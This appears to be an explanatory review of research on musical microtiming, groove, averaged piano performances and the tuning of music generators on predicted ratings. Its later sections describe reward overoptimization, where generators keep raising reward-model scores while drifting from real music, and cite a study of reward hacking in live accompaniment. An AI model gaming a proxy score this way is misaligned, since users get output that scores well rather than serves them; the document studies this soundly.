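Experts said the quantized version made them want to move, yet they moved less to it than to the tight version. Senn and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. A follower of Keil could argue that the experts' bodies responded to a missing human quality in a way the questionnaire didn't detect. Across all listeners and clips, the reported urge to move and actual head movement had a correlation of only 0.15, so each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

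If the body does respond to something that people don't report, training on ratings can't preserve it. But the evidence that it does is fragile. The experts' movement goes from 3.12 at a 40% reduction to 3.34 at 60% and 2.97 at 80%, so it doesn't change smoothly as the timing tightens. The 60% and 80% versions differ in their typical deviation by only 3 milliseconds in funk and 4.5 in swing. The tight version also did not differ significantly from the original. The participants were sitting at a desk in an office, which is not a usual setting for dancing.

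### Within one player's part, or between players

Quantized music did better in two earlier experiments, both from 2013. In one, Frühauf, Kopiez and Platz took a basic rock drum pattern, with steady eighth notes on the hi-hat, and moved every bass drum stroke or every snare stroke early or late by 15 or 25 milliseconds. According to a 2017 paper by Senn and colleagues, the exact version got the highest groove ratings, and ratings fell as the displacement grew. Moving the snare lowered ratings more than moving the bass drum, and early strokes lowered them more than late ones. Timing accounted for 71% of the relevant variation in ratings, a very large effect.

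Davies, Madison and colleagues used short samba, funk and jazz rhythms, with timing deviations based partly on analyses of real music. Listeners again rated the quantized versions higher. Kilchenmann and Senn object that the deviations were identical in every bar, so the larger ones may have sounded like a wobble rather than people playing together. They object similarly to the rock pattern, where a few displaced strokes stood out against an otherwise perfect grid. In terms of the sum above, both experiments added a pattern but no fluctuation.

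Senn and colleagues tested part of this in 2017 with another 160 listeners. They quantized the same funk and swing recordings, then added a fixed shift of 8, 16 or 24 milliseconds, early or late. In one series they shifted only the snare drum, which put it out of time with the rest of the drum kit. In the other they shifted the whole bass part against the drums.

Moving the snare lowered the groove ratings, but moving the bass had no measurable effect. The snare effect was far smaller than in the rock experiment, accounting for about 1% of the variation in irritation. This may be partly because the snare part in these recordings was busier and often very soft, which made a displaced stroke harder to notice. A design flaw also weakened the test, because the researchers had to discard the ratings of the quantized clips.

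They attribute the difference to listeners being used to hearing separate instruments at slightly different times. Sound takes about 2.9 milliseconds to travel a meter, so a bass that arrives 24 milliseconds late could be standing about 8 meters further away. The parts of a drum kit are all in one place, so a late snare sounds like a mistake. Two other results they describe fit this explanation. Butterfield found in 2010 that listeners could barely tell whether bass or drums came first when the gap was 30 milliseconds or less. Matsushita and Nomura found in 2016 that ratings fell when they shifted the bass by up to 62.5 milliseconds, the equivalent of 21 meters, which is too far apart for a duo.

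A constant timing discrepancy of ordinary size between bass and drums neither helped nor hurt. This fits poorly with Keil's theory, which is about discrepancies between players. But the theory concerns how players continually adjust to one another, and a fixed shift involves no such adjustment.

Comparing the two sets of experiments gives some support to the objection about artificial patterns. For experts listening to funk, irritation rose faster with fixed snare displacements than with the musicians' own deviations of comparable relative size. But this was the only significant result among twelve combinations of style, expertise and rating scale. It shows that experts tolerate played deviations better than artificial ones, not that they want them.

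In *The Tight-interlocked Rhythm Section*, Hofmann, Wesolowski and Goebl (2017) let listeners set the timing themselves. They recorded six jazz trios, drawn from one saxophonist, two bassists and three drummers, playing without a metronome. While listening to the recordings, 26 people, most of them professional musicians, moved a slider that tightened or loosened the timing of the bass and drums. On average they chose timing that was tighter than the original but not fully quantized, with gaps between instruments of less than 19 milliseconds. They chose somewhat looser timing when the saxophone was also playing.

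Hofmann and colleagues conclude that listeners like a rhythm section tight enough for its notes to fuse but still recognizably human. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because fully quantized timing lay at the extreme end of the range. Any scatter in the choices would pull the average away from it, even if it were the most popular single setting. Still, listeners could compare versions directly, and this is one of the few experiments in which listeners favored some deviation over none.

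### Random fluctuation and the pattern of swing

The clearest test of timing fluctuation alone comes from jazz piano. For *Microtiming Deviations and Swing Feel in Jazz*, Datseris, Ziereis and colleagues (2019) recorded a professional pianist playing twelve jazz standards over a quantized bass and drum track. They calculated the pianist's average position for the long and short notes of each beat, and counted only departures from those averages as deviations. Their quantized version therefore kept the average swing ratio and any steady tendency to play behind the beat. It also kept the pianist's loudness and pedaling.

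Each piece had four versions: original, quantized, with deviations doubled, and with deviations inverted so that early notes became late and late notes early. In an online survey, 160 people, nearly all of them musicians, rated 60-second clips. Each person heard only one version of any piece and answered the question "Does it swing?" on a scale from 1 to 4.

Listeners rated the quantized versions slightly higher than the originals. The odds of a higher rating were 1.65 times those of the originals, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.65. If a listener had an even chance of giving the original at least a 3, the chance would be 62% for the quantized version and 19% for the doubled version, which had an odds ratio of 0.23. Professional jazz musicians gave lower ratings overall, but timing affected their ratings in much the same way as everyone else's.

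Listeners also found the quantized versions just as natural as the originals. That goes against the common belief that exact timing sounds mechanical, at least when the rest of the performance is human. It is weaker evidence about pieces in which loudness and phrasing are mechanical too.

Inverting the deviations did not significantly change ratings on average, though it lowered them for two of the twelve pieces. Inversion should have lowered ratings more if the direction of each small deviation carried expressive meaning. Datseris and colleagues explain that a pianist who is early on one note tends to be early on the next, with a correlation of around 0.5, so inversion usually shifts neighboring notes together and leaves the rhythm between them nearly intact.

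The same research group then tested the pattern of the timing in an experiment that Nelias and colleagues published in 2022. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *What is This Thing Called Swing?* describes how they started from quantized piano solos in three pieces and made two more versions of each. In one, they delayed all the soloist's notes by the same amount. In the other, they delayed only the downbeats (here, the first of the two notes in every beat) and kept the offbeats in time with the bass and drums. According to Nature Asia's press release, the delay was 30 milliseconds, and the listeners were 19 semi-professional and 18 professional jazz musicians.

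Delaying only the downbeats made the odds of a higher swing rating 7.5 times those of the quantized version, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 17.5. At that ratio, a 50% chance of a high rating would become 88%. Delaying every note had no significant effect on swing ratings, so playing behind the band was not enough to raise them. Groove ratings followed a similar pattern, with much smaller differences.

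The researchers also analyzed 456 recorded jazz performances and found that almost all the soloists delayed their downbeats, by 30 milliseconds on average, as Science News reports in *Here's where jazz gets its swing*. So the musicians in the experiment preferred a habit that is widespread in the style. But Theo Geisel, who initiated the project, says in the institute's press release, *The secret of swing*, that professionals heard a "pleasant friction" between soloist and band but could not determine what caused it.

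The result partly supports Keil, since a discrepancy between soloist and rhythm section did create swing. But the discrepancy was perfectly regular, and the best-rated version contained no random fluctuation, so software could reproduce it exactly. The result also doesn't contradict the earlier piano experiment, in which the quantized versions kept the pianist's average placement of notes. In those recordings the pianist's average downbeat was never more than about 10 milliseconds from the beat, so there was little delay to preserve. The 2022 experiment also has limits. It used three pieces and no listeners from outside jazz, and the raters could compare the versions with one another.

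Audio software often has a "humanize" function that shifts each note by an independent random amount. Human timing instead tends to drift, so that a player runs slightly ahead for a while and then slightly behind. Engineers call such drift 1/f noise because slower variations are stronger, with strength inversely proportional to their frequency f. Hennig, Fleischmann and colleagues (2011) compared the two kinds of deviation in *The Nature and Perception of Fluctuations in Human Musical Rhythms*. Listeners significantly preferred music with 1/f deviations, as Räsänen, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2015) report in *Fluctuations of Hi-Hat Timing and Dynamics in a Virtuoso Drum Track*.

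This preference is between two kinds of irregularity, so it doesn't show that people prefer either one to exact timing. It does show that adding random jitter is a poor way to restore what quantizing removes. Colley and Dean (2019), in *Origins of 1/f noise in human music performance from short-range autocorrelations*, found that several short-range dependencies between nearby notes can produce the same statistical pattern as the drift, so the drift doesn't require musicians to have a long memory of their own timing.

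*Coupled-oscillator-humanizer revealed possible ensemble players' ability to discriminate cross-correlation structures* (2025) compared simulated pairs of drummers who adapted to each other's timing with pairs whose timing was random. Participants more often called the adapting pairs human-like. Some people with ensemble experience could partly tell the two apart, while people without it had difficulty. The difference between these groups was statistically borderline, and participants judged how human the drumming sounded, not how much they liked it. But mutual adaptation is close to what Keil had in mind, and most groove experiments leave it out because they use fixed displacements.

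### How much would a rater notice?

Timing is only a small part of what makes people want to move. In a 2011 study by Madison and colleagues, which Kilchenmann and Senn summarize, 19 listeners rated 100 commercial recordings from five genres. Groove ratings were related to how clearly the beat stood out and how many notes there were, but not to microtiming. In *What musicians do to induce the sensation of groove*, Madison and Sioros (2014) asked four musicians to play melodies with as much groove as possible and with as little as possible. The musicians added syncopation (accents off the main beats) and faster notes to increase groove, and tended to use deadpan timing and break up the regular pulse to reduce it. So musicians associate stiff timing with a lack of groove, even though listeners in other experiments rated quantized performances highly.

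If a generator tuned on ratings lost random timing fluctuations, most listeners would probably rate its music no lower, and its jazz piano might score slightly higher. With a weak KL penalty, even that small advantage in ratings could lead to exact timing in nearly all the output. Where ratings are equal, as they were for the funk and swing duo, any stiffness would have to come from the base model or from errors in the reward model.

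Losing a timing pattern that belongs to a style can matter much more. A jazz solo with every downbeat exactly on time would have the kind of regularity that trained jazz musicians rate clearly lower for swing. We don't know whether general raters would notice, because none took part in that experiment, but non-experts were less sensitive than experts in the funk and swing tests. A developer who wanted to keep such patterns would do better to recruit raters who know the style than to collect more ratings from people who don't.

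Experts' head movement is the main sign that quantizing might take away something that ratings don't measure. Longer listening might reveal other losses. The funk and swing clips lasted 20 seconds and the piano clips a minute, which is long enough to hear whether a rhythm grooves but not whether exact timing becomes tiresome over an album.

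## Do listeners prefer an average performance or an individual one?

A solo pianist stretches and hurries the written rhythm (rubato) far more than the players in the groove experiments did, and no two pianists do it in quite the same way. A generator of piano music could therefore keep the rubato but lose whatever makes one player sound different from another. In 1997 Bruno Repp, a researcher at Haskins Laboratories, tested how listeners respond to that kind of loss by averaging a set of piano performances and having experienced listeners rank the average against the originals.

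### Repp's average pianist

The method starts from a timing profile, which lists the time from the start of each note to the start of the next. *A microcosm of musical expression* (Repp, 1998) describes these profiles for the opening of Chopin's Etude in E major. After the upbeat, the passage has 36 intervals, which would all be the same length if a pianist followed the score literally. To average several performances, researchers take the mean length of each interval across the pianists and synthesize a performance with those lengths.

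An averaged performance keeps what the pianists have in common, so it isn't flat. If all 15 pianists hold a half-second note for an extra 300 milliseconds, the averaged note is also 300 milliseconds longer, but if only one does, it is 20 milliseconds longer. When the pianists' quirks are unrelated, averaging 15 performances shrinks them to about a quarter of their usual size.

*How to quantify individuality in music performance?* (Wöllner, 2013) describes two experiments by Repp in which listeners ranked the averaged timing higher for quality than the pianists' own timing, but lower for individuality. The quality result held for both student and professional pianists, including some whose timing was far from the average. Repp called the experiments preliminary, but Wolf and colleagues reported replicating them successfully in 2018.

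Goebl (1999), in *Analysis of piano performance*, made a fuller average from 22 Viennese pianists, who all played the same Etude and Chopin Ballade on a computer-controlled concert grand. Goebl averaged their timing, their loudness and the small gaps between the notes of a chord, then added articulation and pedaling artificially. Goebl found the result acceptable and accurate, but lacking in individuality and a bit monotonous in phrasing and tempo. This was Goebl's own impression, not the result of a listening test. The excerpts were 21 and 45 bars long, whereas the Chopin passage that Repp measured lasts only about 20 seconds, so Goebl had more time to notice monotony.

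Wöllner attributes the high ranking to prototypes. People form a mental average of the faces, voices or performances they have encountered, and they find things close to it easier to process and often more attractive. Averaged faces and voices also get higher attractiveness ratings. A simpler explanation is that averaging removes misjudgments along with quirks. If a student rushes one phrase and drags another, averaging that performance with 14 others makes both mistakes smaller, so the result sounds better. The rankings are consistent with either explanation.

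The advantage in quality also doesn't extend to every kind of performance. Wöllner and colleagues used motion capture to record twelve orchestral conductors beating time to a metronome and averaged their movements into a display of moving dots. People tapped along more steadily and accurately with the averaged conductor, whose movements were smoother. They judged it more conventional but didn't rate it significantly higher for quality or clarity of beat, and they found the individual conductors more expressive.

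Wöllner concludes that individuality should be measured against the average performance, not against a mechanical rendering of the score. Early twentieth-century players used a lot of rubato because their listeners expected it, so heavy rubato in one of their recordings doesn't necessarily show individuality. By the same reasoning, a generator's output could have plenty of expressive timing without sounding individual.

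### How far the average resembles a tuned model

Repp's experiment is the closest human counterpart to tuning a generator on predicted average ratings. When asked to rank performances for individuality, listeners noticed that the average performance lacked it, yet they still ranked that performance higher for quality. A reward model trained only on their quality rankings would learn to favor the average performance, and its training data would not show that listeners had noticed the lack of individuality.

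An average can also win without being anyone's favorite. If ten listeners each ranked a different pianist first and the averaged version second, the averaged version would have a mean rank of 2, while no pianist could do better than 2.8. Nine of the ten listeners would also prefer the averaged version to any given pianist. A generator heavily optimized for those preferences would produce only the averaged version, and none of the listeners would get the performance they liked best.

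The analogy fails in some ways, though. Repp averaged performances, while a reward model averages opinions, and the average opinion can favor an extreme performance if most listeners love it. The two methods favor the same performance only under special conditions, such as when the squared-distance rule from the earlier timing example holds and the players' habits match the spread of listeners' tastes. Repp's average also drew on real musicianship at every note, whereas a tuned generator can drift toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Finally, the average performance's low rank for individuality doesn't show how much listeners minded the lack of it.

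Averaging also works best when players broadly agree. In a 1997 analysis, Repp found at least three ways of timing the Chopin passage among 15 recordings, but only three pianists used one of them and only one used another, so the average mostly reflected a single approach. Goebl likewise notes that averaging made sense because the 22 pianists played so similarly.

Repp found at least four timing strategies in 115 recordings made between 1927 and 1995. Some pianists slowed down a lot at the end of each melodic gesture, while others sped up within a gesture and did not slow at the end. Some held the first downbeat extremely long, and some slowed both within and between gestures. Most combined these strategies in their own proportions, and no two timing profiles were the same. If half the pianists slow down at a given point and the other half push ahead, the average does neither. We don't know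 whether listeners would still rank that average highly.

### How much timing and loudness matter

In a later part of the same project, Repp asked four judges to rate the overall aesthetic quality of more than 100 of these recordings on a ten-point scale. Sixteen measures of timing and loudness explained only 9 to 18% of the variance in their ratings. With about 115 recordings, sixteen sets of random numbers would explain roughly 14% on average if all of them were included in the calculation. Unless Repp corrected for this, the measures could be only very weakly related to the ratings.

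Timing explained much more of the variance, 53%, when one of the judges rated synthesized performances that copied the pianists' timing but were otherwise identical. Repp concluded that the judges of the original recordings were responding mainly to qualities the measurements had missed, such as texture and tone. Very different patterns of timing and loudness can be acceptable in the same music, as long as these other qualities are present.

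This limits what we can conclude from the averaging experiments. According to Wöllner, Repp gave every version the same loudness, tone and pitch, and timing has the most influence under those conditions. (Goebl's description, however, suggests that Repp also averaged loudness.) Average timing might bring little or no advantage in a full recording.

The finding also gives some reason to expect variety to survive tuning, since tuning preserves the relative proportions of styles that get equal scores. If the KL penalty is weak, though, even small differences in score may change those proportions substantially.

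### Whether a phrase fits what came before

An unusual choice can sound right in one performance and wrong in another. In *On the contextual appropriateness of expression*, Timmers took six pianists' recordings of a phrase from Beethoven's Paisiello Variations, cut each in two, and joined every first half to every second half, adjusting tempo and loudness to smooth the joins. Then 39 advanced classical musicians, 25 of them professionals, rated how well the second half continued the first in each of the 36 versions.

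The same second half could get a high or a low rating depending on what preceded it. Two of the six were rated highly after their own pianist's opening and poorly after all the others. Twenty of the musicians also rated the halves separately, and these ratings explained only 3% of the variance in the average ratings of the joined versions. A better predictor was the halves' similarity in rubato, loudness pattern, articulation, the length of the grace notes (short ornamental notes) and the gap between melody and accompaniment.

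One pianist used about twice as much rubato as anyone else, connected the notes most smoothly and let the melody run furthest ahead of the accompaniment. Both halves of this performance got high ratings when heard alone, so experienced listeners don't always prefer a typical performance. But when the second half followed other pianists' openings, it was one of the two lowest rated. The two second halves that suited the most openings came from pianists whose playing got only middling ratings when heard alone. A strongly individual style seems to need consistency throughout a performance, while a moderate one can be combined with almost any other.

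Timmers asked listeners directly about fit, which probably made them pay more attention to it. The listeners also disagreed a good deal, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between two people's ratings. Still, the result shows another weakness of scoring a recording window by window, as Audiobox Aesthetics does. The model might detect a clash within a window, but it can't compare a boldly shaped phrase with the previous one half a minute earlier, so its scores wouldn't reflect the consistency that makes the boldness work.

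### Can listeners tell players apart?

Individuality can matter to listeners only if they can hear it. Pianists have consistent habits in how they spread chords, bend the tempo and connect notes, according to Bernays and Traube's summary of earlier research. *Perceiving individuality in harpsichord performance* (Koren and Gingras, 2014) tested whether listeners notice such habits in players they have never heard. The study used the harpsichord because it allows little control of loudness or tone, so listeners must identify a player mostly by timing and articulation.

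Six professional harpsichordists each recorded two Baroque pieces twice. Twenty musicians and twenty people with little or no musical training heard excerpts of 8 to 15 seconds and sorted them into six groups, one for each player. Of the 40 listeners, 26 did significantly better than chance: 17 musicians and 9 of the others. Only the musicians did better than chance at matching performances of the two different pieces by the same player. Optimizing music for ratings from people with little or no training may therefore do little to preserve the differences between players.

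Listeners relied mostly on a player's overall tempo and, to a lesser extent, on how far apart the player spread notes written to be played together. Note-by-note timing patterns didn't predict which excerpts listeners grouped together. If this holds for other instruments, a generator that always used one tempo and one way of spreading chords would lose much of what helps listeners tell players apart, even if it shaped every phrase differently.

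Listeners' ability to sort excerpts by player doesn't show which ones they enjoy. Prize-winning harpsichordists were no easier to identify than the others, although Koren and Gingras describe an earlier organ study in which prize-winners were easier to identify. They also report that listeners in Repp's 1997 work heard more individuality in world-famous pianists than in graduate students. So great players can be more distinctive than students, even though an average of several performances ranks higher for quality than most of the performances used to make it.

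### Machine performances that are flat before any tuning

Music can also come out flat without any tuning on ratings. Since the 1980s, researchers have worked on systems that turn a written score into an expressive performance. According to their published descriptions, the systems discussed here follow hand-written rules or learn from examples of human playing, not from listeners' ratings.

RenCon, a contest for these systems, returned in 2025 after a twelve-year break. *RenCon 2025* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live final in Daejeon, South Korea. Eight systems had 48 hours to prepare a newly composed set of variations in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and Rachmaninoff. A trained concert pianist recorded the same piece after seven hours of practice. The audience heard all nine performances in random order, without names, and 48 people rated them.

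The pianist scored 4.40 out of 5, the best system 3.62 and the worst 1.79. Thirty-six of the 48 listeners picked out the human, where guessing would have produced about five correct answers. Listeners preferred human playing much more clearly here than in the groove experiments, but the systems differed from the pianist in far more than a few milliseconds of timing.

Performances with wider variation in loudness tended to get higher scores. Tempo range was related to the scores more weakly and less consistently. Two systems that kept almost exactly to the written timing scored 2.90 and 2.52, in the middle of the table and ahead of some that varied the tempo more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stable tempo is acceptable and may be preferable to poorly chosen deviations.

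These patterns come from only a handful of performances, and the organizers had adjusted the systems' loudness by ear to suit the piano and the hall. If the patterns hold more widely, tuning could make a generator's tempo steadier even when listeners enjoy good rubato. A generator that places rubato badly would score higher by using none. Once the tuned model rarely used rubato, it would produce few examples that could be used in further training to improve its placement.

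Typical expression also did fairly well at the contest. Director Musices, which uses general rules for shaping phrases, won an earlier online round that had no human competitor and came second among the systems in the live final. But its live score was 3.06, well below that of the pianist, who had studied the piece.

*Peransformer* (He, Zeng and Wang, 2025) found more direct evidence of flatness by asking 60 people to rate the expressiveness of one-minute piano clips from four systems, human pianists and the bare score played literally. For timing, three of the systems scored about the same as the bare score and the fourth scored lower, while the human pianists scored significantly higher. For loudness, two of the systems came close to the human level. The study discarded responses that rated the bare score above the human for overall expressiveness, which probably exaggerates the human lead.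 The ratings also don't show which clips people preferred, since listeners can recognize expressiveness without enjoying it.

The way researchers train such systems may partly explain this. He and colleagues trained one version of their model only to minimize the squared difference between its output and human performances. When a passage could be played in several ways, the output that minimizes squared error is their average, so this training pushes the model toward the kind of average that Repp calculated. This version had 12% less error in note length and 7% less in loudness than the full model, which also learned from a second network trained to distinguish its output from human playing. But it also stayed closer to the written score and varied less in tempo, articulation and loudness.

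Repp's averages ranked high for quality, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the machine version sounded so plain. Repp averaged different pianists at the same point in the same piece, which preserved the lingering they shared. A model that can't predict from the notes where pianists linger also has to average across different places. Lingering in one phrase then cancels hurrying in another, and the result can be flatter than an average of real pianists. The study by He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their observation that the output resembled the score more than it resembled human playing.

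Ordinary training doesn't always produce flat performances. *Pianist Transformer* (You, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a very large collection of piano data and then on scores matched with human performances. The model learns how probable each possible value is instead of making a single best guess, so if half of pianists linger on a note and half don't, it can do either rather than linger for half as long. In a test with 39 listeners and six 15-second clips, the model got 32.7% of first-place votes and the human recordings 30.8%. Their average ranks did not differ significantly.

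The model also had higher average ratings than the human recordings for rhythm, articulation and human-likeness, but not for loudness. You et al. attribute its success to consistently high quality across these dimensions, where individual human performances were more uneven. Repp's average pianist may have ranked high for a similar reason, since it had fewer weak moments than the pianists whose performances were averaged. But Repp also asked listeners about individuality, and they noticed that the average lacked it. You et al. did not ask about individuality, and their 15-second clips gave a distinctive player little time to establish a style.

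## What happens to music when a model is trained on predicted ratings?

In listening tests, people have usually preferred the tuned music generator to its base model. The first large test was Google DeepMind's *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), which tuned MusicLM, a model that generates 30-second clips from written descriptions. *MusicRL* used three scores as rewards. The first measures how well a clip fits its description. The second predicts ratings of acoustic quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, from raters told to judge only the sound. The third predicts which clip a user would choose. To train the third, the team collected 300,000 choices on a public website, where people typed a request, heard two clips from MusicLM and could give one a trophy.

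Raters with broad listening experience then compared clips made from 101 descriptions. Excluding ties, they chose the version tuned on fit and acoustic quality over the base model 83% of the time. They chose the version tuned on predicted user choices over the base model 74% of the time, and a version given both kinds of tuning in turn 87% of the time.

Longer training appeared to make the music worse. When the team tuned only on acoustic quality, predicted user preference began to fall after 10,000 steps. Tuning on predicted user choices caused problems sooner, within about 2,000 steps, and long training on that score made clips match their descriptions much less well. But the evidence for this decline comes from other models' scores, and the paper reports no listening test of the later versions. One of those models, the preference predictor, picks the clip that a user chose only 60% of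 the time. The team decided which versions to test by checking the scores and listening to the output, and stopped each stage of tuning at 10,000 steps or earlier. The raters therefore judged only models whose tuning had been stopped in time.

The predicted gains also look inflated. Tuning on user choices raised the predicted preference score from −1.5 to more than 1.5. On a Bradley-Terry scale, a 3-point lead means users would pick the tuned clip about 95% of the time, but raters picked it in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the raters were not the users, and the highest scores may come from later in training than the version the raters heard. Still, overoptimization would produce a gap in this direction.

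Cideron and colleagues also tried to find out what users' choices were based on. Users chose the clip that better fit the description in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with better acoustic quality in 53.3%. When the preference predictor received only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. So users were responding largely to something other than these two qualities, and part of it takes more than a few seconds to hear. The paper doesn't measure variety within or between clips.

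### A piano generator tuned for predicted enjoyment

Jonason and colleagues examined how tuning changes the notes. Their piano generator was trained on about 217,000 files. In each round of tuning, it wrote eight pieces for each of eight prompts, which specified little more than a time signature and a tempo. Audiobox Aesthetics predicted how enjoyable each piece would be, and training favored pieces that scored above the average for their prompt. Each score's distance from that average was divided by the standard deviation of the prompt's eight scores. The KL penalty had β = 0.04, and 200 rounds took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

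Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated up to 30 clips each for enjoyment, from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had made them. The base model's clips averaged 4.08, and the tuned model's averaged 1.22 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). The benefit varied between listeners, and the fitted statistical model implies that about 8% of similar listeners would enjoy the tuned model's clips no more than the base model's.

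Tuning mostly increased the variation within clips, whereas over-regularization should have reduced it. The researchers compared 1,000 clips from each model and found that the tuned clips had a wider range of loudness, a wider range of pitch and apparently more notes from outside the prevailing scale. Clips with no variation in loudness also became rarer. However, the number of notes per clip clustered around 70, and beats without a note almost disappeared. The loss of empty beats resembles the earlier invented example, in which tuning eliminated the style with long silences.

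The disappearance of silence isn't necessarily a loss, because some of the base model's silences were failures. A few prompts in the listening test produced no sound at all. A wide range of loudness doesn't prove expressive playing either, since loud and soft notes in random order would have the same range. The researchers measured eight features of the notes, none of which concerns timing relative to the beat.

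They then pushed the tuning further in two runs of 1,000 rounds each, one with the same KL penalty and one with no penalty. Predicted enjoyment rose higher, and the clips became much more alike. The evidence for this similarity is a set of averaged piano rolls, which are charts of a piece's notes by time and pitch. If 1,000 clips all differ, the average of their charts is a blur. After aggressive tuning, the average showed distinct patterns, which means that many clips had the same notes at the same moments. The paper gives no diversity score, so we can't compare the size of this collapse with that in other systems.

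It also reports no listening test of the over-tuned versions. The 14 listeners heard only the base model and the model after 200 rounds, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed the over-tuned clips less. Including those clips in the same test might have answered this, because each listener heard about 15 clips from each model in one sitting, enough to notice a repeated pattern.

Tuned clips often got higher predicted enjoyment than real performances. Audiobox Aesthetics gave 7.60 to Ashkenazy's recording of a Chopin waltz, 6.27 to a live performance by the jazz pianist Hiromi Uehara and 5.96 to a John Cage sonata for prepared piano. Jonason and colleagues take the tuned model's high scores as a sign of the predictor's limits. Their test of five software pianos supports this reading. The average enjoyment score for the same ten pieces ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 depending on the piano.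 Changing only the piano sound therefore moved the average nearly as much as the gap between the Ashkenazy and Uehara scores.

### A steadier tempo, further from real music

Developers have deliberately made tempo more regular. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned two text-to-music generators, the larger being the billion-parameter MelodyFlow. The base model produced 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions. The researchers automatically scored every clip on fit to the description, Audiobox production quality, and a property they call semantic consistency. A pair of clips entered the training data only if one beat the other by a wide margin on one score and at least a moderate margin on the other two. The researchers then ran DPO on about 90,000 such pairs.

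The consistency score comes from a network that learned to fill in hidden stretches of music, not from predicted ratings. The researchers sorted the network's internal representations of sound into 1,024 clusters, and a clip scores high if its sound is close to the center of some cluster at each moment. They interpret a high score as musical coherence. But the formula only averages how closely each moment matches a cluster, so it may also reward typical sounds and penalize those that fall between clusters. The researchers noticed that silence and noise could score very high too, so they set an upper limit to exclude them.

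The paper measures rhythmic stability by the standard deviation of a program's tempo estimates over successive 3.33-second stretches of music. Tuning the larger generator lowered this deviation from 8.01 to 6.11 beats per minute, which the paper counts as an improvement. The output also moved much further from the real music in MusicCaps, with Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) rising from 4.96 to 11.26.

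Human raters still preferred the tuned model. Five raters compared each of 100 pairs of clips, and the researchers report wins minus losses as a percentage. The tuned model led by 17 points, give or take about 10, both overall and for musicality, which the instructions describe as being more pleasing, interesting and creative. It led by 43 points for audio quality, and the two models followed the description about equally well.

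The tempo figure can't separate fewer errors from less expressive timing. A ten-second clip gives only three estimates, and quite different events can produce similar numbers:

- A band plays at 120 beats per minute and slows to 105 for the final phrase. The estimates are 120, 120 and 105, with a standard deviation of 7.1.
- A generator loses the beat in the middle of a clip and recovers. The estimates are 120, 105 and 120, and the standard deviation is again 7.1.
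- A drummer keeps perfect time, but the program mistakes one stretch for half speed. The estimates are 120, 120 and 60, and the standard deviation is 28.3.

The third case could account for the whole improvement. If every clip were perfectly steady and the only variation came from misreadings of this kind, a fall in the share of misread clips from 28% to 22% would lower the average spread from about 8 to about 6. A clearer drumbeat might be enough to reduce misreadings by that much.

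The measure also doesn't capture the small timing deviations that the groove experiments tested, because a snare drum that comes 20 milliseconds late in every bar leaves the tempo unchanged. Ziv and colleagues don't report the tempo spread of real recordings, so we can't tell whether 8.01 or 6.11 is closer to how musicians play.

Further tests on the smaller generator show which reward made the tempo steadier. These tests calculate FAD against a private collection of high-quality instrumental tracks.

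| Rewards used in tuning | Tempo spread | Predicted enjoyment | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.77 | 6.90 | 0.78 |
| Fit | 8.40 | 7.21 | 1.04 |
| Fit and production quality | 8.06 | 7.47 | 1.99 |
| Fit, production quality and consistency | 6.00 | 7.55 | 1.76 |
| Fit, production quality and predicted enjoyment | 8.19 | 7.70 | 2.32 |

The tempo became steadier only when the developers added a consistency score to the reward. The two rewards that predict human ratings, production quality and enjoyment, left the spread in tempo slightly above the base model's. This is evidence against the idea that predicted ratings push a generator toward a rigid tempo, at least with this predictor and this rough measure.

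Poor reference recordings may explain part of the rise in FAD, but not all of it. Gui and colleagues found that the captions for many MusicCaps clips describe poor sound, so a generator with cleaner sound should have a higher FAD against that set. Against the private high-quality tracks, the larger generator's FAD still rose, but only from 1.73 to 2.73.

Another part may come from the sentence added before every description, which requests scores in the top 1%. The researchers also trained a version of the smaller generator with such sentences but without DPO. Its FAD on MusicCaps was 8.73, compared with 2.70 for the base model and 6.47 for the version with DPO. Requesting exceptional scores can evidently move the output away from real music even without preference optimization. We can't tell from these figures whether the clips became more alike, because FAD combines a shift in the average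 with a change in spread.

The benefit of tuning seems to depend on the genre. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the tuned model, annotators gave it 0.63 for funk and 0.37 for electronic music, but only 0.08 for classical and acoustic music. That pattern would make sense if listeners valued a steady tempo more in dance music. But the classical and acoustic score has an uncertainty of ±0.44, so the real difference between genres could be small.

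### Three rounds of tuning on song scores

In *JAM*, Liu, Hung and colleagues (2026) show how the distance from real music changes as tuning continues. Their system generates whole songs from lyrics, and the user specifies when each word starts and ends. In each round, the model produced five versions of every song, which were scored by SongEval, a reward model trained on musicians' ratings of full songs. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to favor the highest-scoring version over the lowest. The updated model generated the songs for the next round.

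| | Before tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted musicality (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.62 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Predicted enjoyment (1 to 10) | 7.00 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 7.42 |
| FAD | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.204 |

The first round raised the scores and brought the songs closer to real music. The later rounds kept raising the scores but moved the songs away from real music again, and the third round raised both scores the least. The two generators in *TuneJury* showed a similar contrast, depending on their starting scores. A plausible explanation is that early tuning removes obvious faults that real songs don't have, while later tuning optimizes for whatever else the score rewards.

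Liu and colleagues reduced the drift by also training the model to reproduce real songs. In the third round, this lowered FAD from 0.204 to 0.179 and reduced predicted musicality by only 0.02 points, so at least some of the drift wasn't needed to get the higher score.

Eight musically trained annotators rated songs that this system and four others made from ten sets of lyrics. They gave it the highest marks for enjoyment, 3.48 out of 5 compared with 3.00 for the runner-up. They didn't hear the version from before tuning, so the system's lead could be partly or wholly due to its other features, such as its control over the timing of words.

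### An accompanist that repeats safe chords

A musician who plays with a generator for several minutes has more chances to notice sameness than a rater who hears one short clip. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that adds chords to a melody while someone plays it. The program has to choose each chord before the next note is played.

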